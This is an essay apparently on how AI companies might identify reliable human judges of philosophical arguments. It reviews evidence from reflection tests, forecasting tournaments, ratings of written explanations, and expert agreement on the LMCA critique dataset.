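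The tests measured correctness, but only on short questions with agreed answers. An LSAT question may ask what follows from a passage, but an overseer also has to decide whether the premises are true. A study of trainee schoolteachers in Colombia tested something closer to rating arguments. Prinzing and Vazquez report that Farieta and Delprato matched students who had studied philosophy with similar students who had not, and that philosophy seemed to improve their ability to reconstruct and evaluate the arguments in a text. A philosophy degree is therefore a reasonable sign of somewhat better reasoning, but a weak basis for choosing between two people who both have one.

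### Reflection and open-mindedness

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check an attractive first answer before accepting it. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

In *Philosophical Temperament*, Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) tested more than 4,000 people and found that philosophers were significantly more reflective than others with the same level of education. The researchers couldn't tell whether philosophy makes people reflective or reflective people choose philosophy. Self-selection must account for some of the difference, because Prinzing and Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population.

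The test questions have correct answers, but this does not show that people who get them right also judge philosophical questions correctly. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd, 2022) compared reflection scores with philosophical views in two samples totaling 1,299 philosophers and other people. In the second sample, people who gave more correct answers on a new 14-question test were less likely to believe in God (r = −0.35), and more likely to be physicalists (r = 0.29) and to favor diverting the trolley in the trolley problem (r = 0.19).

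These correlations would be evidence that reflective people have better philosophical judgment only if we already knew that atheism and physicalism were true. If both are false, more reflective people are more often wrong about them. The correlations also depend on who takes the test. On the original three questions, the correlation with belief in God was −0.08 in the first sample and −0.26 in the second. When Byrd controlled for factors such as education, personality and mathematical ability, most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared, but the links to views about God, science and language remained.

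Nine of the 14 new questions test something closer to what an overseer does. In one, people are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and must decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. It doesn't follow, although roses are flowers. To answer correctly, people have to set aside their opinion of the conclusion, as an overseer must when rating arguments. But the published correlations are for the whole test, and an overseer will rarely see an argument whose flaw is this simple.

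The test also has practical problems as a way of selecting people. In Byrd's first study, 28 per cent of participants said they already knew the original questions, and candidates for a well-paid job would have reason to look them up. Easton (2021), in *Women and ‘the philosophical personality’*, notes that men tend to score higher than women. An employer who selected on the score would therefore favour men without knowing whether the difference is related to skill at judging arguments.

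Actively open-minded thinking is a related marker. Byrd measured it by asking people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as that people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Higher scores were again associated with atheism and with turning the trolley, even after controlling for reflection and education, but this again doesn't show who is right. Applicants could also raise their scores by giving the answers that sound open-minded, which they can't do on the bat-and-ball question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock does include open-mindedness among the traits of typical superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Their record gives open-mindedness some connection to correctness, but only in forecasting.

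### A forecasting record

Tetlock began studying forecasts because of a puzzle much like the one the PhilPapers surveys raise. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so it was unclear what made them experts. Unlike philosophers, these analysts could make predictions that someone could later check.

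A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. Calibration is valuable in an overseer, who has to know when to be unsure, but it isn't enough. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Another gives a 90 per cent chance on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90 per cent of them. She gives a 10 per cent chance on the rest, and it rains on 10 per cent of those. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

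The Brier score captures this difference. For each forecast, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.09.

Forecasting is an attractive proxy for philosophical judgment because forecasters must weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and their scores depend on what happens rather than on colleagues' opinions. Tournaments have also produced a lot of data. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, scored more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years.

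Forecasting skill is fairly stable. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate, and they found that intelligence also consistently predicts accuracy. The best estimate of this stability comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where forecasters' accuracy in one season of a large geopolitical tournament correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. Of two forecasters, the one with the better record would therefore do better again about three times out of four. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each accuracy score by the share of questions the person had answered, so part of the correlation may reflect consistent effort rather than skill.

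Such a record takes time to build. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, distinguishing skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, and collecting enough answers took nine months. Most candidates for overseer jobs won't have a record like this.

The bigger problem is that nobody seems to have tested whether good forecasters are also good at judging philosophical arguments. There is some evidence on the easier question of whether forecasting skill carries over from world politics to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

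For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the figure was already $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. He thinks he went wrong partly because he expected a rate of progress between the old one and the faster one that began in 2024. Superforecasters may have made the same mistake, since they tend to rely on past rates, which works well only until the rate changes.

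These results are evidence against assuming that forecasting skill is general, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be because nearly all the questions were about the speed of AI progress. Someone who misjudged that speed would get most of them wrong, which is closer to one error than to many separate ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might have been the most accurate group and the company leaders the least. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

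Knowledge of AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. An employer should probably look for both a good forecasting record and knowledge of AI, and treat a record in geopolitics as only modest evidence of someone's judgment about AI.

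AI systems raise the same question about transfer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other types, such as what would happen if some other event occurred first. These systems also make a forecasting record easier to fake. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, in August 2026. A candidate could now build an excellent record by copying one of them.

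### The quality of written reasoning

A manager could also ask candidates to explain their reasoning in writing. Karvetski and colleagues studied such explanations in the same tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters often wrote a short explanation alongside their probability estimates, so the researchers could check whether people who wrote better explanations made better forecasts.

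Researchers listed 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics from similar past events, expressing extreme confidence or looking only for confirming evidence. They predicted how each would relate to accuracy. GPT-4o then scored 55,463 explanations from 0 to 2 on every pattern, and a statistical model combined the scores into one measure of quality.

This measure correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The first figure is low partly because single outcomes are noisy. An event may happen even when a forecaster had excellent reasons for calling it 10 per cent likely. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this noise. The measure was better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best, so an employer could use something like it to screen out weak candidates but would need another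 way to choose among the rest.

For the last season, the researchers also had 58,104 human ratings of 5,190 explanations. The raters were forecasters in the same tournament who had already answered the same questions. They scored each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practices that the organisers had refined over four seasons. They were therefore better placed to judge the explanations than a typical manager would be.

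The raters agreed only modestly. Pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations had an average correlation of 0.33 and an average kappa of 0.24. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the scale to high and low ratings, pairs agreed 68.6 per cent of the time, but the kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 64 per cent of the time.

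Using more raters can fix this problem. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each explanation received about 11 ratings, so with r = 0.33 the reliability of the averages would be about 0.84. A second panel of the same kind would have ranked the explanations in much the same way. Yet the average ratings had almost no validity, correlating at only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. A manager who chose between two forecasts by picking the one with the higher-rated explanation would get the more accurate one about 52 per cent of the time.

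The raters did badly because they gave the wrong weight to the features they noticed. Karvetski and colleagues used the same features to predict both the ratings and the accuracy of the forecasts. The table shows the weight of three features in each prediction, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the explanation | Weight in human ratings | Weight in predicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Largest of all, positive | Small, negative |
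| Reliance on facts | Fairly large, positive | Little |
| Extreme confidence | Almost none | Largest of all, negative |

The raters tended to reward patterns associated with accuracy and to penalise those associated with error, such as vague generalities and gut feelings. But they strongly favoured long explanations, which were no more accurate than short ones, and largely failed to penalise overconfidence.

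The AI-based measure correlated with accuracy at 0.23 on the same explanations, three times the correlation for human ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and the human raters did not. Whether the explanation matched the probability was one of the best predictors of accuracy, and the raters could not check it. They might also have noticed more overconfidence if they had seen that a forecaster was 99 per cent sure.

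Human ratings were much more useful for judging people than for judging single forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations, average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.40. The AI-based measure correlated at 0.50, but the difference was not statistically significant. The higher-rated of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 63 per cent of the time. Length was also less misleading for judging people, since those who generally wrote more were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.24), perhaps because they put in more effort. A manager would therefore learn more from many samples of a candidate's reasoning than from one impressive essay.

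Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 42,809 explanations from a different experiment, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants had rated how much each explanation helped them update their own forecasts. These ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than the AI-based measure did (0.19 against 0.16), but human ratings were again worse at identifying accurate forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). The tournament's checklist may therefore partly explain the near-zero validity found there. Raters again preferred longer explanations, and length was the best single predictor of their ratings.

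All this evidence is about forecasting, where a good explanation should lead to an accurate probability. A philosophical argument can be excellent and still have a false conclusion, so someone rating arguments isn't trying to predict the same thing. People may also leave out their real reasons or invent better ones afterwards. But there is no obvious reason why raters would be less impressed by length when judging philosophy. The problem may even be worse there, because raters never see an outcome that proves them wrong. This is a particular concern with AI systems, which can easily write a long, detailed case for almost anything.

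### Proposals without validation data

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, has suggested other signs of good judgment, such as uncertainty about philosophical questions and the ability to notice problems that others neglect. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discusses "illegible problems", which are crucially important issues that almost nobody is aware of. Dai also worries that status games distort important discussions, which would be a reason not to choose judges by how esteemed they are. Nobody appears to have tested whether people with these traits judge philosophical arguments better.

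The forecasting data offer a little indirect support for valuing uncertainty. Explanations that expressed extreme confidence tended to accompany less accurate forecasts, and a pattern that Karvetski and colleagues called "wallowing in uncertainty" was associated with slightly better accuracy (r = 0.12), although they had expected the opposite. But forecasters who express too much uncertainty lose points when events turn out as everyone expected. A philosopher who is unsure about everything faces no such penalty, so a manager would find it hard to distinguish good judgment from a reluctance to commit.

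Noticing neglected problems is even harder to measure. Counting the problems someone raised before those problems attracted wide attention would reward influence and miss people whose correct warnings were ignored. Researchers could instead give candidates old papers in which somebody later found a serious flaw, and see who finds it without help. This test would track correctness more closely, but it could only cover flaws that people eventually noticed.

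## Can experts agree on the quality of arguments when they disagree on conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues found fairly close agreement among the six people who rated philosophical arguments for a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). One might have expected these raters to agree even less than the forecasters who rated one another's explanations. LMCA was built to test how well AI systems judge arguments, so the researchers first had to find out how consistently people judge them.

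Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. A position can be a one-line claim or a long essay, and the topics include decision theory, AI safety, ethics and politics. The 2025 version contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, and AI models wrote about half of the critiques. The team has since expanded the dataset, but the detailed results on agreement come from the 2025 version.

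### Why arguments might be easier to judge

The project relies on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially in context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that trolley cases show that people care about more than consequences. His objection is sensible if Alice has said nothing about such cases, but it adds little if she has already explained why she accepts utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts on them.

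Cooper and colleagues also think it sometimes helps to score an argument's qualities separately. For example, the objection from infinite amounts of well-being is hard to fault, but it is less central to the theory than the trolley objection. The trolley objection always relies on intuitions that Alice may not share. Two raters could agree on all of this and still disagree about which objection is better, if one gives more weight to how central an objection is and the other to how hard it is to answer.

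### How raters score a critique

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. One of the positions they rated is an argument against the familiar claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, both of which look like plain statements of fact. One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that the argument works only if premise 2 means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The table shows the scores from Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order.

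| Score | What it measures | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 / 0 / 0.10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.90 / 1 / 1 |
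| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 / 0 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 1 / 1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise is only a claim about what someone believes, so even a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The AI model Claude Opus 4 missed this flaw and gave the critique 0.9 overall, one of its largest differences from the human ratings.

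The critique of premise 2 is much better, but a strength of 1, which means complete refutation, seems slightly generous. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 doesn't mention obligations and has moral consequences only because Aunt Dahlia happens to have moral beliefs. If she had opinions only about the weather, the defender might add, nobody would call the premise a moral claim. The critique probably survives this reply, but some philosophers would not consider it a complete refutation.

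Centrality measures how much of a position depends on the claim a critique attacks, and strength measures how far the critique refutes that claim. Suppose that, on some position, X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish Z. Z then has a 75 per cent chance. Refuting X would reduce this by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique succeeds completely, its strength is 1. The product of the two scores is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

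The scoring instructions also settle many questions on which sensible raters might differ. Raters give no credit for strength to an appeal to authority, such as the fact that most philosophers reject dualism, or to a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who holds the position would obviously know it already. When a position is ambiguous, they judge the critique mainly against the plausible reading on which it does worst. Some of the agreement between raters therefore comes from following the same detailed instructions, and raters without them would probably agree less.

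### Measuring the distance between two ratings

To compare a rater or an AI model with a human standard, Cooper and colleagues mainly use a weighted average of the differences between their scores:

distance = 0.5 × |difference in overall| + 0.2 × |difference in centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |difference in clarity| + 0.1 × |difference in correctness| + 0.05 × |difference in dead weight| + 0.05 × |difference in single issue|

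If clarity is below 0.5 in the human standard, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge whether it is correct.

On the critique of premise 1, Nguyen's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.05 on overall and 0.10 on the product, a distance of 0.045. Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on both and by 1 on correctness, a distance of 0.73. For comparison, two ratings that differ by 0.1 on both overall and the product, and agree on everything else, are about 0.07 apart.

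The measure multiplies centrality by strength because raters often divide the same overall judgment differently between the two. One critique is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think strategically. Lukas Finnveden gave it a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94, while Nguyen gave it 0.50 and 0.55. The products are 0.32 and 0.28, so they almost agree about how much damage the critique does, even though their strength ratings differ sharply.

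### Six raters and 52 critiques

The main test of agreement used a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Finnveden rated the first 23. The raters could not see each other's ratings at this stage, and Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons related to the arguments themselves, not because other people disagreed.

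The standard was the average of everyone's final ratings. Raters' first ratings differed from this average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169.

The standard slightly favours the human raters, because each person's own final ratings are part of the average. With four to six raters per critique, a rater's distance from the average of the others would be about a quarter larger, or roughly 0.07 to 0.09 for the final ratings. The raters also shaped the standard by arguing with one another, and GPT-5 was not part of those discussions.

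Comparing ratings with one person's first ratings avoids these problems. The table shows how far the ratings from three raters and GPT-5 were from Cooper's first ratings, on the critiques that both she and the other rater had rated.

| Rater | Shared critiques | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
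| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

By the rough guide above, a distance of 0.14 to 0.16 means two people typically differed by a little over 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is probably a better indication than the test's final figures of how closely two overseers would agree if each rated an argument once, working alone.

Average distances can also make agreement look better than it is. The mean overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, so raters who gave almost everything low scores would often be close to one another even if they hadn't noticed the same flaws. It therefore helps to check whether they rank critiques of the same position in the same order. Cooper and colleagues do this with a ranking error that penalises each reversed pair by the gap between the two critiques in the human standard, and each tie by half that gap.

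On the test set, the raters' first ratings had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.068. Random scores had an error of 0.173 on the full dataset, but this is only a loose comparison because the critiques were different. With 19 positions, the margins of error are large, and GPT-5's includes zero. Still, the raters' errors are low enough to suggest that they seldom disagreed about which of two critiques was clearly better.

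### What re-checking achieved

Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings, and their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Everyone's final ratings were between 0.058 and 0.069 from that average, so she made at least 70 per cent of her total improvement on her own. Many errors in a first rating therefore seem to be oversights that the same person can find by looking again, which takes much less time than a day of meetings.

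Cooper could also see the best AI judges' judgments while re-checking, though this seemed to help little compared with simply looking again. A bigger problem is that the final average was not independent of her, since it included her own final ratings and she may have persuaded the others in the meetings. To show that she had moved towards the others' views on her own, one would have to compare her re-checked ratings with the others' first ratings. If her re-checked ratings were also closer to these than her original ratings were, that would be rather good evidence that the raters were detecting something in the arguments, because people who merely have different tastes don't usually converge by thinking again alone.

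### What the raters disagreed about

Large initial disagreements most often arose because raters had read a position or critique differently, or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Some were substantive disputes about whether a line of argument was right. Disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged how much of a critique was true, and raters usually resolved these easily.

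Raters had particular trouble with vague critiques. A critique may hint at a good objection without quite stating it, and a rater who already knows the objection can read it into the text. AI-written critiques sometimes make a correct point and then add an example that reveals a misunderstanding of it. One rater may give credit for the point, while another takes the example as evidence that the critique never really made the point.

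Ratings of an argument also depend on how much background knowledge the rater uses. For example, one position holds that using IVF to choose a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. Its critic appeals to person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. A different embryo would have become a different child, so on such a view the parents have not wronged the deaf child. There are well-known objections to person-affecting views, though many people find this critique compelling at first. Someone who takes those objections into account will score the critique lower than someone who rates it at face value. In such cases an expert may disagree with a beginner because the expert knows more, and two experts may disagree because they don't know how much of their knowledge to use.

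Cooper and colleagues take these problems as support for their claim that context makes arguments easier to rate, because raters could see from a fuller position what its author already knows. This is plausible, but they did not compare ratings of the same critiques with and without extra context.

After the discussion, the vast majority of the large disagreements had shrunk so that no two raters' scores differed by more than 0.3. This is a generous standard for calling a disagreement resolved, because a score of 0.5 means that a critique poses a significant problem for the position and 0.2 means that it poses a fairly minor one. An overseer might well send an argument back at 0.5 and accept it at 0.2.

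Three disagreements remained larger than that. In one, the raters had read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can restrict freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed theirs at birth. The claim implies that only the first is free to walk, which seems odd because neither can. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while Kastner and Nguyen rated it 0.70 and Oesterheld 0.78. They disagreed about whether the comparison is intuitively convincing, which is a case judgment. When an argument depends on a case, rating the argument is no more reliable than judging the case, so the experiments on order and framing are relevant here too.

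The last critique was of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 (Oesterheld) to 0.70 (Kastner), with Nguyen at 0.40 and Cooper at 0.45. The raters disagreed about whether someone making the proposal would already have taken this objection into account. Such a person presumably knows that relocating people overrides their choices, but may not have considered how much that matters. The text is short and clear, so better writing would not have prevented this dispute.

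### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The index combines LMCA with two other benchmarks to measure how well AI models reason about conceptual questions. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index. ACCoRD, which makes up 20 per cent, checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. The remaining 20 per cent comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

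On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100. The estimated maximum is about 91, because even the best possible ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The ceiling of 85 is therefore a correlation of about 0.85, which the team estimated from the agreement between raters. If the only flaw in the human ratings is independent random error, two equally careful sets should correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 squared). Pairs of raters in the forecasting tournament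 had an average correlation of only 0.33.

Other attempts to have experts rate written work have produced less agreement than LMCA. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a 2017 study by Wachsmuth and colleagues in which seven experts rated the quality of arguments. Their agreement was at most 0.22 on alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and the two experts who agreed most reached only 0.35 to 0.39.

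Scientists have similar trouble agreeing on criticisms of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged 908 criticisms from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But they put nearly all the criticisms in the same category, so they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. They agreed 59.9 per cent of the time on how significant a criticism was (kappa 0.31). In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five experienced markers barely agreed on which physics essays were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.054.

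These studies used different statistics and materials, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. LMCA's critiques also vary enormously in quality, which makes agreement easier. The team's long critiques are almost always strong, and the AI-written ones are disproportionately weak. Raters agree more easily when ranking a refutation against a blunder than when ranking two competent objections. If the arguments that reached an overseer varied half as much in quality and the raters' random errors stayed the same size, the correlation of 0.72 would fall to about 0.39.

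### Does agreement show expertise?

Raters can agree because they all recognise how good an argument is or because they all make the same mistake. Suppose that true quality accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in ratings, a shared bias for another 36 per cent, and individual error for the remaining 28. Two raters' scores would correlate at 0.72, but each rater's scores would correlate with true quality at only 0.60 (the square root of 0.36), rather than the 0.85 (the square root of 0.72) expected if they shared no bias. The estimated ceiling is calculated from agreement between raters, so a correlation of 0.72 gives the same ceiling whether or not they share a bias.

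The six raters may well share a bias. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they thank the other two raters, Gloor and Finnveden, for helpful discussions. All six have probably read many of the same arguments and heard one another's opinions of them. Some ratings also depend directly on which conclusion the rater accepts. If a position assumes that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and a critique rejects this, raters can hardly score the critique without taking a side. Six one-boxers would agree about the critique, but six two-boxers would give it the opposite score.

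Although the source of each critique was hidden, raters could often tell when an AI model had written it, and they could presumably recognise some of their own team's long critiques. If they expected the AI critiques to be bad and their team's to be good, this would have increased their agreement whether or not those expectations were right.

Most of the dataset also depends on one person's judgment. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the newer one, and more than half of the newer version's critiques have only one rating. A model that shared the other three raters' opinion of the critique about freedom would have scored worse if only Cooper had rated it. Other researchers now use the ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how far their ratings are from a single human rater's on the dataset's human-written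 critiques, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an AI judge trained on the expert ratings. Any peculiarity in Cooper's judgment could spread to such systems.

However, there is some evidence that people can judge arguments independently of their conclusions. The first ratings were blind, so the raters did not agree merely because they had persuaded each other. They also largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, though this is a single example.

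More capable AI models generally came closer to Cooper's ratings. In the 2025 tests, which used a simple prompt without example ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a ranking error of 0.158, barely better than random scores, while GPT-5 had an error of 0.080. There would be little reason for this trend if her ratings were mostly a matter of personal taste. But a more capable model may also have learnt more about how people in AI safety tend to argue, so the trend doesn't rule out a bias common to that community.

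Even if the ratings are good, they do not show that experts agree more about arguments than about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues say their results fit the view that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes judgments less subjective, but they measured only how much the raters agreed about arguments, not how much the same people agreed about the conclusions. The PhilPapers surveys show that philosophers in general disagree about conclusions, but the six raters are colleagues and may agree about most of them, in which case their agreement about arguments would be unsurprising. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results, in particular because differences in intuition might have mattered more.

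### A test with unconnected philosophers

A replication could address most of these doubts. Researchers would recruit philosophers who don't know the original raters or one another, and who hold opposing views on questions such as Newcomb's problem and utilitarianism. The philosophers would rate the same 52 critiques with the same instructions, without any discussion, and estimate how likely each position's conclusion is to be true. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

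If the new raters' scores matched the original scores about as closely as the original raters' first scores matched one another, the agreement could not be peculiar to one circle. If the new raters agreed with one another but not with the original raters, at least one group would have a shared bias, and a company that hired from either group would be selecting for that bias along with the skill. If the new raters agreed neither with one another nor with the original raters, the original agreement most likely depended on a common background or on long practice with the scoring system. Training the new raters for a few hours with example ratings would help to separate these two explanations.

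The missing comparison is between the philosophers' ratings of the arguments and their opinions about the conclusions. If one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar ratings to critiques of one-boxing, that would strongly support the idea that people can judge arguments without agreeing on the answer. If each side gave lower ratings to critiques of its own view, the ratings would mostly reflect which answer the rater already favored.

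The study would also need a group of intelligent people without philosophical training. If they did as well as the philosophers with the same instructions, the instructions would explain the philosophers' performance, and a company could train overseers without looking for philosophers. If they did worse, for example by accepting the mistaken critique that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument contains an "ought", this would be the best evidence so far that philosophers have a skill at rating arguments which other people lack. Philosophers might still all have learnt the same mistakes, and adding more raters from the profession could not settle whether they had.

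## How can good judges be found when there is no answer key?

Suppose two philosophers give opposite verdicts on the same safety argument, and a manager must decide which to trust. If the manager knew which verdict was right, the company wouldn't need the philosophers. Michael Cholbi calls the moral version of this difficulty the credentials problem. People who are already moral experts don't need to look for others, and everyone else knows too little to tell whether a supposed expert's advice on a hard case is correct. Moral experts may therefore exist without anyone being able to identify them.

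Cholbi argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, good judges are even harder to find, because anyone appointing a moral expert would have to take sides in a debate that philosophers haven't settled. Only a quarter of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey chose the most popular theory of normative ethics.

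Patients can't check a doctor's diagnosis, but they can see whether the treatment works. Sarah McGrath argues that controversial moral questions allow no such independent check, or at least no uncontroversial one. Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that McGrath's arguments imply people are in no position to consider their own judgment on these questions more credible than that of people who disagree.

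This may explain why it seems sensible to take a medicine because a doctor recommends it, but strange to believe that eating meat is wrong just because an ethicist thinks so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that this seems strange because it is odd to defer to an equal, and we have no reason to think the ethicist is better placed to judge than we are. If so, a reliable way to identify better judges would remove much of the objection to relying on them.

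### Five kinds of evidence

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, someone with no expertise in a field, could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. the number of other experts who agree with each of them
3. appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
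4. signs of bias or a conflict of interest
5. past track records

Novices usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but they may notice that one expert replies to every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick and fluent replies, because a good debater can produce them without knowing much.

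Understanding a philosophical argument doesn't make a novice better at judging it, though such arguments look easier because they often contain no technical terms. Anyone can understand the premise that a model which commits no sabotage in tests will commit none in real use, but it is hard to decide whether to believe it. Unanswered objections are also a weaker sign that an argument is unsound in philosophy, where people can nearly always say something in reply. The forecasters who overrated long explanations would probably have been impressed by a long list of replies too.

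Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. When expert X accepts a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false)

If expert Y accepts it too, the odds are multiplied again by

P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1:1 and each expert is right 75 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. X's acceptance raises the odds to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. If Y judges independently, Y's acceptance raises them to 9:1, or 90 per cent. If Y accepts whatever X accepts, the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3:1, even though Y is as reliable as X. Y's acceptance also adds no evidence if Y follows X only some of the time but is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

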